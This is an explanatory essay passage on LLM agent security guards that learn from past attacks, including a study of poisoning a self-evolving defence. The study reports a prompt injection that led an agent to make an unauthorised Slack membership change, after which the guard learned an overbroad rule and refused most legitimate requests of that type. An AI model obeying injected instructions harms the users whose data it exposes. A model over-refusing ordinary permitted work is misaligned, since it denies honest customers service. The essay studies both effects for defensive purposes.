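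A year without attacks isn't a good reason to delete the record, because old techniques keep returning in new jailbreaks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guard that learns from live traffic, points out that memory-based guards must encounter an attack before they can store it, and generalise weakly to variants. If the shop deletes the record, its guard will have to encounter the attack again before it can store it.

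With the same invented figures, retiring the record for a year saves €600. If the tactic returns and attackers try it 20 times before someone restores the record, the missing record costs €6,000. Retiring it therefore makes sense only if the chance of this is below 10%. A fixed expiry date is worse still if attackers learn it, because they can wait until it passes.

A test would be a better guide than an expiry date to when a tactic record should be retired. The operator could run the stored attacks through the guard with and without the record. If a newer guard stops them either way, *b* is close to zero and the record can be retired. The operator should also run real harmless requests, since a record that still stops attacks but makes the guard refuse too many customers probably needs a narrower description. The need for stored attacks in these tests is the best reason to keep some hostile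 text after an investigation ends.

### When the guard's memory is the target

The case for giving tactics to a guard depends on the guard learning the right lesson from each attack. Noor and Jiang (2026) show in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* how an attacker can make a guard learn the wrong one. They studied SED, a defence that reviews each finished episode. If a judge model finds the episode harmful, another model writes a rule for the future.

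In a simulated Slack workspace, a prompt injection led the agent to make an unauthorised change to a private channel's membership. The judge correctly labelled this harmful, but the new rule could be so broad that it classifies membership changes in general as unsafe. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one such episode, it completed 18, or 36%. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%.

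The original injection failed in all 60 later attempts, and unrelated tasks were unaffected. An operator who tracked only successful attacks would have thought the defence was working perfectly. In the second example above, a guard that refused 64% of the similar requests would turn away about 640 honest customers.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, and the system then learned rules from these mislabelled actions. The rule learned from the attack also stayed in memory during later harmless use, though its effect weakened.

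These results cover one defence and a few kinds of request, and most runs used a small Nemotron model. The attack also has to fool the agent first, and three other models resisted the injection, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried five more direct ways to corrupt the defence, such as forging evidence for the judge, and all of them failed. The main danger they found is therefore a higher *f*, not a lower *b*.

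Two changes each reduced wrongful refusals substantially, but neither eliminated them. One was to show the model that writes the rules a harmless example alongside the attack, as MEMBRANE does. The other was to check each new rule before SED saved it. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the same type, and the system tests whether the rule would block them and whether it makes an exception for requests that really come from the user. If the rule is too broad, the system tries up to twice to narrow it so that it still detects the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, ten were too broad, and the check fixed nine of them.

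The shop could run the same kind of check with real customer requests, and let a new rule trigger only an identity check until a person approves it. It should also watch for one kind of request suddenly being refused more often. The risk of poisoning is a reason to control what enters the guard's memory, but not to give the records to the acting agent instead. A bad rule in the guard mostly turns honest customers away, while a bad precedent in the agent's memory can lead the agent to give a customer's address to a stranger.
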